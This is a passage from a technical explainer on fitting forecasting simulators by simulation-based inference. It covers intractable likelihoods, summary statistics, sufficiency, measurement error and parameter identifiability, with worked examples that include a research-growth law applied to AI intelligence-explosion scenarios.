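# Fitting forecasting simulators to data when no likelihood can be written down

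## Simulators without a usable likelihood

Forecasters in many fields use simulators, which are computer programs that take a set of numbers, usually draw some random numbers as well, and return an artificial history. Epidemiologists use them to turn the infectiousness of a virus into a curve of daily cases, and economists use them to turn rules about how households spend and firms hire into a path for unemployment. The unknown numbers the user must supply are the simulator's parameters, written θ. The data, written x, are the observed history or numbers computed from it. Fitting a simulator, which many fields call calibration, means finding the values of θ, or a probability distribution over them, for which the program's output agrees with x.

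The usual way to fit a statistical model starts from its likelihood, p(x|θ), the probability of the observed data x if the parameters had the value θ. Parameter values that make the observed data more probable get more support. For a simple model, a statistician can write the likelihood down as a formula. For many simulators nobody can, even with access to all the code, and the likelihood is then called "intractable". Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, describe this problem in particle physics, population genetics, epidemiology, economics and climate science, among other fields. They call the methods that deal with it simulation-based inference. They consider the older name, "likelihood-free inference", a misnomer, because the likelihood exists and most of the methods try to estimate it.

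### Adding up every hidden path

What blocks the calculation is the part of the simulation that nobody observes. In the description that Cranmer and colleagues give, the program receives θ and then draws a series of hidden states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, each from a distribution that can depend on θ and on the states already drawn. At the end it produces x from a distribution that depends on θ and on the whole hidden path, z. Many different paths could lead to the same x, so the probability of x is a sum over all of them:

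p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x, z|θ) dz

The integrand is the joint probability of the data and one path through the program. It is often easy to compute because it is the product of the probabilities of the individual draws, p(z₁|θ) · p(z₂|θ, z₁) · … · p(x|θ, z), and the programmer chose each distribution. The integral is hard to compute because it covers every path the program could have taken.

*Latent Target Score Matching, with an application to Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) gives the example of a ball falling through rows of nails. Each nail sends the ball left or right, z is the list of bounces, and x is the bin where the ball lands. With 20 rows there are 1,048,576 paths, of which 184,756 end in the middle bin. If every nail sends the ball right with the same probability θ, all paths to a given bin are equally likely and the sum over paths reduces to the binomial formula. If the probability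 differs from nail to nail, that formula no longer applies, but one can still compute the likelihood row by row, tracking the probability that the ball is at each of at most 21 positions, because the next bounce depends only on where the ball is now.

An agent-based model offers no such shortcut. It simulates many people, households or firms that follow rules and react to one another. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes the general form. In each period, every agent updates its state in response to its neighbours, its surroundings and its own behaviour, typically with some randomness. The observer usually sees only aggregates such as the unemployment rate.

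A simulator might follow a village of 1,000 households, each in or out of work, every month for ten years. If the data show 50 households out of work in the first month, they could be any of about 10^85 different groups of 50. The households are not interchangeable, because one with savings, or with neighbours in work, behaves differently the next month from one without. The row-by-row calculation therefore cannot track only the number out of work. It would have to carry a separate probability for each of the 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible states of the village through 120 months. Real models have even more possible states, because they describe each household by much more than whether it is in work.

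It is also impractical to run the program many times at a single value of θ and count how often it reproduces the record exactly. If each month's figure had an independent one-in-twenty chance of coming out right, all 120 would match in about one run in 10^156. Runs are also slow. In Chopra's own benchmark, one run of a conventional model of New York City's 8.4 million inhabitants takes 50 hours. Chopra's software cuts that to five minutes, but it does not make the integral any smaller.

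Economists have found a way around this problem for an important class of models, in which households differ in wealth and income. The hidden state in these models is the whole distribution of household circumstances, which has infinitely many dimensions. *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2026) treats the model as linear in the economy-wide variables because the full nonlinear solution is computationally intractable. A linear approximation is normally good for modest disturbances around a normal state, so it suits business cycles better than a forecast of growth many times faster than any on record.

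### When the likelihood is easy

The difficulty disappears when the data show everything that matters and each step has a known distribution. Suppose that next year's level of some technology depends only on this year's level, on known inputs and on a random disturbance, and that the level is on record for every year. The probability of the whole record is then a product of one-step probabilities, which is how Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set up their likelihood:

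p(x|θ) = p(x₂|x₁, θ) · p(x₃|x₂, θ) · … · p(xₙ|xₙ₋₁, θ)

Ten annual readings give a likelihood with nine factors, one for each pair of consecutive readings. The likelihood can sometimes be computed even when the system changes unobserved between readings. For certain random processes, including one that Erdil and colleagues adapt to research progress, a known formula gives the probability of moving from one reading to the next, accounting for every possible path between them. In linear models with normally distributed noise, a recursion called the Kalman filter computes the integral over hidden states exactly.

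A simulator with no random draws returns one history for each θ, so the likelihood follows once the analyst assumes a distribution for the measurement error. But every evaluation requires a run of the simulator. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) observe in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that common ways of fitting economic simulators need many hundreds of thousands of evaluations. At an hour each, even 100,000 runs would take more than eleven years on one machine.

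When the likelihood takes little computation to evaluate, it is normally better to use it. The reason given in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) is that working with the likelihood directly typically takes less computation than simulation-based methods for comparable accuracy.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian inference turns a likelihood into probabilities for θ. It begins with a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the parameters before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after taking account of the data:

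p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) · p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x), called the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It is the same for every θ and only scales the posterior so that the probabilities add up to one. It is hard to compute with many parameters, but the standard algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, does not need it. The algorithm takes a random walk through parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires the likelihood, so the algorithm cannot run when the likelihood is intractable.

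A posterior can have a shape that a single best estimate can't convey. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) simulate a ball thrown at an unknown angle with a fixed force, a random tailwind and some error in measuring the distance. When the ball lands 13 metres away, the posterior for the angle has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw both reach 13 metres and a throw in between goes further.

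Frequentist inference, the main alternative to the Bayesian approach, treats θ as fixed but unknown and constructs intervals that would contain it in a stated share of repeated experiments. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, favour Bayesian methods where there are only a few observations and good prior information, and frequentist ones where no prior is defensible. A forecaster of the world economy has only one history and cannot repeat it, which is a reason to prefer Bayesian methods. However, a reader who rejects the prior has reason to reject the posterior too.

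Fitting differs from drawing parameters from a prior and running the simulator forward, which is very common and takes less computation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drew six inputs from separate ranges 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing power and human researchers held fixed. Tadepalli used evidence to set each range, but did not compare the complete model's output with an observed history or give less weight to draws that failed to match it. Tadepalli therefore describes the 49% as a share of draws, not as the probability of an explosion.

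### A test case with a known answer

An analyst can test a method on a problem whose exact posterior is known before trusting it on a simulator whose posterior is unknown. The simplest useful test problem has a single parameter θ, with prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simulator outputs x = θ + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the observed value is x = 1. The noise is a hidden state, but for any θ only one value of it, 1 − θ, could have produced the observation, so the integral over paths reduces to a single term.

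Leaving out constants, the prior is exp(−θ²/2). The noise has variance 0.25, so the likelihood of x = 1 is exp(−(1 − θ)²/(2 × 0.25)), or exp(−2(1 − θ)²). To multiply them, add the exponents and complete the square:

−θ²/2 − 2(1 − θ)² = −2.5θ² + 4θ − 2 = −2.5(θ − 0.8)² − 0.4

The last term does not involve θ, so it goes into the evidence. The rest is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, since 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5. The observation has moved the mean most of the way from 0 to the observed value of 1 because it is four times as precise as the prior (1/0.25 against 1/1). The standard deviation has fallen from 1 to about 0.45. A method that returns a mean of 0.8 with a variance of 0.3 has the right mean but overstates the uncertainty, and checking only the best estimate would miss this error.

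### The research law

A more substantial example comes from growth economics. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity, and others have since applied it to particular technologies, software among them:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology, for instance how much useful work software gets out of a given amount of computing, and its growth rate is the proportional increase per year. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is the return to parallel effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate only about 1.4 times, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, doubling the level of technology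 halves its growth rate for the same research input.

If A and I both grow at steady rates, the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find must offset the speedup from extra research, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues calculate r for the United States from 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, rose 1.41% a year while research input rose 5.15%, so r is roughly 0.27.

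The law behaves differently once AI supplies the research input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many automated researchers, so I = kA for some constant k, and the law becomes

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

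When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and progress slows as A rises. When r is 1, growth is steady, and when r is above 1, each advance speeds up the next. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three branches of AI research, which makes each doubling of A take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value after about 17 months. If the doublings kept shortening at this rate, A would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues reject this outcome as physically impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The estimates are also uncertain, and for two of the three branches the 90% interval for r extends below 1.

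The substitution I = kA also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) make the outcome depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If this elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps the effective research input, however many automated researchers there are. Growth then explodes only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible.

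When A and I are both recorded, a version of the law with random disturbances has the easy likelihood, the product of one-step probabilities. But Erdil and colleagues point out that analysts infer most measures of efficiency from other data, and outsiders do not know how AI companies divide their computing between experiments and automated researchers. If a simulator treats those quantities as hidden states, its likelihood again requires integrating over them.

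### Four families of methods

The methods that avoid evaluating the likelihood fall into four families:

- Simulated moments, with its close relative indirect inference, searches for the parameter values at which chosen statistics of the simulated histories, such as averages and correlations, come closest to the same statistics in the data.
- Approximate Bayesian computation draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator at each, and keeps the values whose output lands near the data.
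- Neural estimation trains a neural network on many pairs of parameters and simulated data, so that it can return an approximate posterior, or a stand-in for the likelihood, when it receives the real data.
- Emulation replaces a slow simulator with a fast statistical approximation that carries a stated uncertainty, and the analyst searches the parameter space with that.

Dyer and colleagues argue that a major drawback of moment matching and other methods that minimise a distance is that they give a single best value of θ, whereas a Bayesian method gives a distribution over θ.

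The work follows much the same order for all four. The analyst chooses the data and the summary statistics (the numbers that stand in for a full history), checks which parameters those data could determine, and then fits the simulator. Testing comes next, partly on artificial data whose true parameters are known, and forecasting comes last. If the fit fails its tests, the analyst revisits the data, the method or the simulator before forecasting.

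## Choosing the data and statistics to match

To fit the simulator, the analyst first chooses summary statistics on which the simulated and observed histories should agree. For the village of 1,000 households, one might be the average unemployment rate over the ten years, and another how long a rise in unemployment tends to last. No fitting method can recover information about θ that the chosen statistics leave out.

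### Sufficiency, worked by hand

A statistic S(x) is sufficient for θ if the posterior given S(x) equals the posterior given the full data, whatever the prior:

p(θ|S(x)) = p(θ|x)

Ronald Fisher wrote in 1922 that a sufficient statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample" (quoted in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*). Equivalently, S is sufficient if the likelihood splits into two factors, one that contains θ and depends on the data only through S(x), and one that does not contain θ. The factor without θ cancels in Bayes' rule.

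A simple growth model shows the test at work. Let y be the logarithm of some level, such as output or technology, so that the yearly change in y is roughly the growth rate. Suppose y rises each year by a constant drift a plus a normal random shock whose standard deviation σ is known. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + a + σεₜ

Write Δₜ for the growth in year t, which is yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Leaving out constants, the likelihood of n years is exp(−Σ(Δₜ − a)²/(2σ²)), and expanding the square gives

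Σ(Δₜ − a)² = ΣΔₜ² − 2aΣΔₜ + na²

The term ΣΔₜ² does not contain a, so it belongs to the factor that cancels. The data and a appear together only in the term containing ΣΔₜ. The intermediate values in that sum cancel, leaving yₙ − y₀, so the first and last values contain all the information about the drift.

The best estimate of the drift a is (yₙ − y₀)/n, with a standard error of σ/√n. *Optimal Stopping and Utility in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance* (2019) shows that, in the continuous-time version of the model, this error depends on the span of time covered, not on how often readings are taken. If shocks have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year, 25 years of data give a standard error of 0.6 points, whether the readings are yearly or monthly. More frequent readings do improve the estimate of σ.

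Now suppose growth accelerates, so that expected growth in year t is a + b(t − m), where m is the midpoint of the period, a is the average drift and b is the acceleration. The b terms add up to zero over the period, so the distribution of yₙ − y₀ is the same for every b, and the end points carry no information about acceleration. For example, a history with log growth of 2% in each of 50 years ends at the same level as one with 1% for 25 years and 3% for the next 25. Expanding the square again gives the missing statistic, Σ(t − m)Δₜ, which weights late growth positively and early growth negatively.

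An analyst who matched only total growth could not tell an explosive simulator, with r above 1, from a steady one. Even a statistic that measures acceleration may provide only weak evidence of it. With 3-point annual shocks to growth, if expected growth climbed steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 years, the estimated acceleration would typically be only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

### Why not match everything

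The full history is always sufficient, but matching all of it is impractical for the same reason that exact matches were so rare in the village. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, worked out how fast the difficulty grows with the number of statistics. In approximate Bayesian computation, the analyst discards any run whose statistics lie farther than a tolerance h from the observed ones. With d statistics and a small h, the share of runs kept is proportional to h^d. Halving the tolerance therefore halves the number of runs kept if there is one statistic, and divides it by about 1,000 if there are ten.

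They also calculated that, with the best tolerance for N runs, the squared error that the approximation adds shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of statistics. Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as many runs with one statistic and 64 times as many with 20. An uninformative statistic reduces accuracy, because the analyst then discards good parameter values whose simulations fail to match a number unrelated to θ.

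### Hand-picked statistics and stylised facts

Some simple models have small sets of sufficient statistics. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a family of linear time-series models with normal noise, for which the correlations between a series and its own past values are sufficient. For complex nonlinear simulators, a sufficient set is generally unknown, and modellers have usually chosen statistics by judgement.

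Economists often start with "stylised facts", broad regularities that recur across countries and periods. For example, investment varies more than consumption over the business cycle, and large movements in share prices come in clusters. A stylised fact does not depend on the accuracy of any single series, but simulators with quite different mechanisms can reproduce the same one. It constrains θ more tightly if the analyst turns it into a number with a margin of error, such as the ratio of the standard deviation of investment to that of consumption.

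Deistler and colleagues give another reason for picking statistics by hand. Scientists may know that their simulator cannot capture some features of the data, and can leave those features out of the comparison. This offers some protection against misspecification, where no parameter values make the simulator behave like the real process. For example, a growth simulator without wars cannot reproduce the volatility of 1914 to 1945, and making it match that volatility will distort some other parameter. But an analyst who drops every statistic the simulator gets wrong will always report a good fit, so it is better to choose and justify the exclusions before the first run.

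### The posterior mean as a statistic

Fearnhead and Prangle replaced much of this judgement with a calculation. They proved that the statistics giving the smallest expected squared error in the estimated parameters are the posterior means, one for each parameter. In the one-parameter test case the posterior mean is 0.8x, so comparing posterior means is the same as comparing x.

For a real simulator the posterior mean is unknown, so Fearnhead and Prangle estimate it by regression. The analyst draws many parameter values, simulates a history from each, and regresses the parameter on the simulated data. The regression can include hundreds of features. In one application they used every data point together with its square, cube and fourth power. The fitted formula then serves as the summary statistic in a new round of approximate Bayesian computation. They keep this final round because the regression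 alone gives a single estimate without a distribution around it. For the random walk, the regression would give every year's growth nearly the same weight, so it would in effect recover yₙ − y₀.

Using the posterior mean as a summary statistic preserves the centre of the posterior but can lose its shape. In *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, Li and Tang (2026) tested it on an artificial problem with five parameters and a posterior with four symmetric peaks. The data fit equally well with either sign of two of the parameters, so the posterior mean of those two is zero whatever their size and gives no information about them. On a measure of the gap between the estimated and exact posteriors, which is zero when they coincide, a method based on the posterior mean scored 0.095 to 0.099, while methods that learned their statistics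 scored 0.022 to 0.028.

### Statistics learned by neural networks

To learn the statistics, the analyst trains two networks together. The first compresses each simulated history into a few numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a distribution over θ. Training brings this distribution as close as possible to the posterior given the full history. The first network can output more numbers than there are parameters, so it can keep information that the posterior mean loses. Li and Tang use twice as many numbers as parameters.

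The advantage of learning was smaller in their second test, an epidemic model with two parameters, 80 noisy observations and only 768 simulated histories for training. The average error in the parameters was 0.051 for the posterior-mean method and 0.039 to 0.071 for the learned methods before a further round of simulation. One learned method was badly overconfident: its 95% intervals contained the true transmission rate only 68% of the time. Because it used so few simulations, this test is more relevant than the first to a forecaster whose simulator takes an hour to run.

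In *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) use random statistics instead of learned ones. Each statistic takes a randomly weighted sum of a few consecutive values, applies a cosine, and averages the result over the whole series. They prove that, for a simulator with p parameters, 2p + 1 such statistics are enough for the posterior to close in on the true values as the series length and the number of simulations grow. Across four simulators, random statistics did about as well as the better of two trained networks and took less computation. But the proof assumes that the series settles into a fixed long-run distribution, which the level of a growing economy never does. Their shortest test series also had 250 observations, whereas an annual series that starts in 1950 has fewer than 80.

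### Trending series

Many standard statistics rely on a stable mean and variance. In the random walk with drift, the logarithm of the level has mean y₀ + at and variance σ²t after t years, and both change every year. The average level from 1950 to 2020 therefore depends mostly on the choice of dates. The usual remedy is to compare growth rates. *Stochastic and deterministic trends* explains that taking yearly differences of a series with a random trend leaves a constant drift plus noise with stable properties.

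When growth accelerates, differencing is not enough because the growth rate also has a trend. The analyst can instead start the simulator from the observed state in each year t, simulate year t + 1, and record the error. If the simulator and θ are right, these one-step-ahead errors average zero throughout, however fast the level is rising. If part of the state is hidden, the analyst must estimate it before each restart.

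One-step comparisons can miss small biases that accumulate, though. A bias of half a percentage point a year is hard to see against shocks of 3 points, but after 30 years the level is about 16% off. A simulator meant for long forecasts therefore also needs a statistic that covers long spans, such as growth over successive decades.

### Measurement error

Recorded history contains measurement errors, so the program has to simulate those too, as the ball-throwing simulator does with its measured distances. Leaving them out biases the fit. Suppose that true growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and that each year's log level is recorded with an independent error of 2 points. Each measured growth rate then includes the errors in two years' levels, so its variance is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and its standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Ignoring the errors would make the economy look much more volatile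 than it is. The data would also show a correlation of −1/3 between one year's growth and the next, because overestimating one year's level makes that year's growth look high and the next year's look low.

Adding noise only to the simulations biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Fearnhead and Prangle consider data with variance σ² and a matching rule that in effect adds noise of variance τ to the simulations only. As data sets accumulate, the estimated variance converges to σ² − τ, so a true variance of 4 is estimated as 3 if τ is 1. They correct this by adding the same noise to the observed statistics.

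The size of the error can be a parameter too. In one of Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's examples, 25 noisy series track the same hidden quantity, and the differences among them show how large the noise is. A single series gives less information about the noise.

Sometimes a few figures in the data are badly wrong. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) handles such errors by replacing the observed statistic with the one whose associated simulated data lie closest to the observations, using a distance that limits the influence of outliers. The method treats the observations as independent draws, so it cannot be applied directly to a growth series.

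### One history

Even a perfect simulator with the correct θ would not reproduce the one real history. With shocks of 3 points a year, two runs at the same θ typically end up about 20% apart after 25 years. A mismatch between the observed and simulated statistics therefore counts against θ only if the observed value lies far out in the spread of values simulated at that θ.

Cutting the history into pieces yields fewer extra cases than it seems to. Seventy years contain 61 ten-year windows, but only seven that don't overlap. Data from 30 countries don't provide 30 independent histories either, because wars, oil prices and new technologies affect many countries at once.

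### Holding data back

Before fitting, the analyst should set aside some real data for testing the forecasts. Deistler and colleagues recommend splitting the simulated data into training, validation and test sets, but those sets are for checking the network, and only real data can show whether the simulator resembles the world.

For a time series, the held-out data should normally come from the end. Removing scattered years makes the test too easy, because the years on either side nearly determine the missing values. In a random walk with 3-point shocks, a missing year can be predicted from its two neighbours with a standard error of about 2%, while a forecast ten years ahead has a standard error of about 9.5% even if the drift is known exactly. The analyst fits the simulator to data up to a cut-off date, forecasts the rest, and scores the forecast. Repeating this from several cut-off dates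 gives more scores, but the forecast periods overlap, so the scores are not independent. If official statisticians later revised the early figures, a fair test uses the version available at the cut-off.

An analyst who picks the statistics or narrows the prior after looking at the last decade of data can no longer use that decade as an independent test. Holding back recent years also leaves little to fit when the record is short, as with the many AI series that cover little more than ten years, and those years may be the most informative about acceleration. An alternative is to hold back a different series, for example by fitting to output and testing on the number of researchers. After the test, the analyst can refit to all the data before making the real forecast.

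### Interpolated points

Many long series contain interpolated values. Estimates of gross world product for early centuries, for example, are decades or more apart, and compilers often interpolate between them. If two estimates a century apart differ by 20% in logs, interpolation gives 100 yearly growth rates of exactly 0.2%. These rates add no information about the drift beyond what the two estimates provide, and they falsely imply that growth did not vary from year to year.

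Suppose an analyst pools those 100 rates with 50 measured ones whose standard deviation is 3 points, and average growth is the same in both stretches. The invented rates lower the pooled standard deviation to about 1.7 points. The standard error of the drift then comes out at 0.14 points when it should be 0.24, which makes the analyst far too confident.

The simulator can run year by year while the analyst compares its output with the data only at dates that have a real estimate rather than an interpolated one. If a statistic needs annual figures, the analyst can keep only those dates from each simulated history and interpolate between them in the same way, so that the simulated and real series contain the same artefact. Interpolation can also spoil a test on held-back data. If a series has real estimates only for 1900 and 2000, the interpolated figure for 1950 is the average of the two,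 so a model fitted to the data up to 1950 has already used the value for 2000.

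## Which parameters the data can determine

Even well-chosen statistics can leave a parameter undetermined when a change in another parameter offsets its effect, so that the simulator returns almost the same history. A parameter is identifiable if the data could determine its value. Checking identifiability before a computationally demanding fit is worthwhile because most fitting algorithms return a value for every parameter, whether or not the data contain any information about it.

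*Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* defines two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is *structurally* identifiable if perfect data, continuous and free of noise, would determine it uniquely. It is *practically* identifiable if the finite, noisy and incomplete data at hand determine it well enough. Structural identifiability fails when, for example, an epidemic simulator uses only the product of the number of contacts a person has each day and the chance that a contact passes on the virus. Ten contacts at 2% and five contacts at 4% then produce the same epidemic, so no amount of case data can separate them. Practical identifiability fails in the 50-year record in which expected growth climbed from 1% to 3%. The acceleration does change the record, but shocks of 3 points a year hide most of the change.

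### The research law on a steady path

In the research law, growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · I^λ, A is technology and I is research input. If both have grown at constant rates, g_A and g_I, the data determine the returns to research, r = λ/β = g_A/g_I, but not λ or β separately. With illustrative growth rates of g_A = 0.5 and g_I = 0.4 a year (in logarithms), r = 1.25. The pairs (λ, β) = (0.25, 0.2), (0.5, 0.4) and (1, 0.8) all have this ratio. If A and I both start at 1, then c = 0.5 for every pair, and the law produces exactly the same history each time.

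Now let AI raise research input tenfold and let input grow in proportion to A from then on, with computing power constant. If A is measured relative to its level at the switch, the law becomes

growth rate of A = g_A · 10^λ · A^(λ−β)

Integrating this from A = 1 to infinity gives the time to explosion:

T = 1 / [(λ − β) · g_A · 10^λ]

| λ | β | Growth rate of A before the switch | Growth rate just after | Time to explosion |
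|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.89 | about 22 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 6 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 year |

Every pair has r above 1, so they all lead to an explosion, but at very different dates. From the top row to the bottom, λ − β rises by a factor of 4 and the boost from the tenfold input, 10^λ, rises by a factor of about 5.6, so the explosion comes about 22 times as fast. The table doesn't cover the full range. The explosion takes 18 days with λ = 2 and β = 1.6, and almost a thousand years with λ = 0.01 and β = 0.008. A can't become infinite, so T is better read as the time by which the law must have broken down.

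### What uneven research input adds

The law has three unknowns, c, β and λ. Erdil and colleagues show that each pair of consecutive readings of A, together with the research input between them, supplies one equation. Three equations therefore require at least four readings, and random noise raises the requirement further. On a perfectly steady path, every extra reading repeats the same equation, so even a thousand readings would not determine all three unknowns.

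The data can separate λ from β when research input departs from its trend. Suppose input doubles overnight in the example above and then resumes its growth of 0.4 a year. The growth rate of A jumps by a factor of 2^λ, from 0.5 to 0.59, 0.71 or 1.0 for the three values of λ in the table. It then drifts back towards 0.5 as ideas get harder to find. The excess growth halves in roughly seven years if λ is 0.25 and in under two years if λ is 1. A settles at about 2.4 times its old path (2^r) whichever pair is right. Only the jump and the speed of the return distinguish the pairs, so an analyst with readings only from before the doubling and long after it can estimate r but not λ and β separately.

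Real series are never perfectly steady, so the problem is practical rather than structural, but it can still be severe. In Erdil and colleagues' United States data, the correlation between log productivity and log research input from 1948 to 2014 is 0.974. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately by 1 − ρ², which leaves the equivalent of about three of the 67 annual readings. They estimate λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They also refitted the model to 100 bootstrap data sets, which are artificial data sets that mimic the original. If λ is assumed to be positive, the median estimate of r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. Without that assumption, the standard error of r is 17.4, because r is a ratio and some of the refits put β close to zero. Six of the 100 refits gave a negative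 λ, and a formal test could not reject λ = 0. These data therefore give only weak evidence that this measure of research input affects productivity.

The open-source chess program Stockfish is a better test case because its developers' testing effort, measured in test runs per day, rose and fell much more unevenly than American research did. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, each with a standard error below 0.08, and r at 0.83. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high, because that shortcut assumes a steady path. However, if developers test more when they expect easy gains, part of the apparent effect of testing is really the effect of good opportunities, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to remove this bias.

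A Bayesian fit can return a posterior even when the data cannot separate the parameters. For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, Erdil and colleagues had a single growth figure, a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Their 90% interval for r narrowed from 0.027–37.5 under the prior to 0.82–2.42, while the interval for λ narrowed much less, from 0.08–12.7 to 0.29–6.0. Reporting only the median, 1.41, would hide that the upper end of the interval is about 20 times the lower end.

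### Stiff and sloppy directions

With two parameters, the combinations that fit equally well lie along a line that an analyst can plot. With 50 parameters there may be dozens of such directions, and the usual tool for finding them is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose the simulator predicts yₜ without random draws, and the errors in measuring yₜ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The entry for parameters i and j is then

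F_ij = (1/σ²) · Σ (∂yₜ/∂θᵢ)(∂yₜ/∂θⱼ)

Each derivative measures how much a prediction changes when one parameter changes slightly. The eigenvectors of the matrix are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how fast the fit worsens as the parameters move along its eigenvector. The standard error in that direction is roughly one over the square root of the eigenvalue. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

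For the research law, let yₜ be the logarithm of the growth rate, which is log c − β log A + λ log I, and treat c as known. On the steady path log I = 0.4t and log A = 0.5t, so the matrix for (λ, β) is Σt²/σ² times

[ 0.16  −0.20 ]
[ −0.20  0.25 ]

The information matrix has eigenvalues 0.41, in the stiff direction, and 0, in the sloppy direction. Moving in the stiff direction raises λ and lowers β, which changes r. Moving in the sloppy direction raises λ and β in the ratio 5 to 4, which keeps r at 1.25. If the correlation between log A and log I is 0.974, as in the American data, the second eigenvalue is small but not zero. With log A and log I scaled to the same variance, the larger eigenvalue is 76 times the smaller, so the standard error in the sloppy direction is about nine times that in the stiff one.

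*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) tested how common this pattern is in 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily biological rhythms. The models had between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and the study measured how far each model's output moved when its parameters changed by small percentages. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move over 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest for the same change in output. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no natural cutoff between important and unimportant combinations of parameters. Most combinations also mixed many parameters, so an analyst cannot usually remove the sloppiness by deleting one parameter.

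They then calculated what a fit to ideal data would achieve, with 100 data points per parameter, 10% errors and a model that was exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters still had 95% intervals whose upper end was more than twice the lower end.

Sloppiness is relative, though, so a direction whose eigenvalue is a millionth of the largest is still well determined if the largest is big enough. For example, eigenvalues of 10⁸ and 10² for the logarithms of two parameter combinations imply standard errors of 0.01% and 10%. Gutenkunst and colleagues also note that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not produce it.

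### Macroeconomic simulators

Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, applied the same method to economics, where even the standard models have well-known identification problems. They ran each model many times at a baseline, shifted each parameter slightly, and averaged the squared changes in output over time and random draws. One model was Mark-0, an agent-based model with individual firms, a single aggregate household sector and 14 parameters. The other six were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which many macroeconomists use to study monetary policy. Three came from a textbook and had 9 to 13 parameters, and other researchers had fitted the remaining three, with 35 to 51 parameters, to data.

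Mark-0 had two stiff directions, and the remaining eigenvalues were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest. Estimating the sloppiest combination as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data, which is more than any economy will ever produce. The equilibrium models' eigenvalues were instead spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Their stiffest directions mostly involved the size and persistence of the random shocks that the modeller feeds in, while parameters describing economic behaviour made little difference to the output.

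*Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) summarises such results as typically two or three combinations of parameters that matter. That fits Mark-0 well, but where the eigenvalues are evenly spread, the number that matter depends on how much data there is. The calculations used simulated series of 5,000 periods for the equilibrium models and 30,000 for Mark-0. If a period is a quarter of a year, 5,000 periods is 1,250 years. A real record of 70 years would determine fewer combinations, and perhaps different ones.

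In Mark-0, the stiff directions point towards thresholds at which the whole economy changes behaviour. One step in the stiffest direction moved the simulated economy from full employment to lasting unemployment, while an equal step in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. Bouchaud concludes that modellers should map these thresholds before fitting an agent-based model. The eigenvalues apply only near one set of parameter values, so a combination of parameters that is sloppy there may matter a great deal on the other side of a threshold.

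### Equifinality and GLUE

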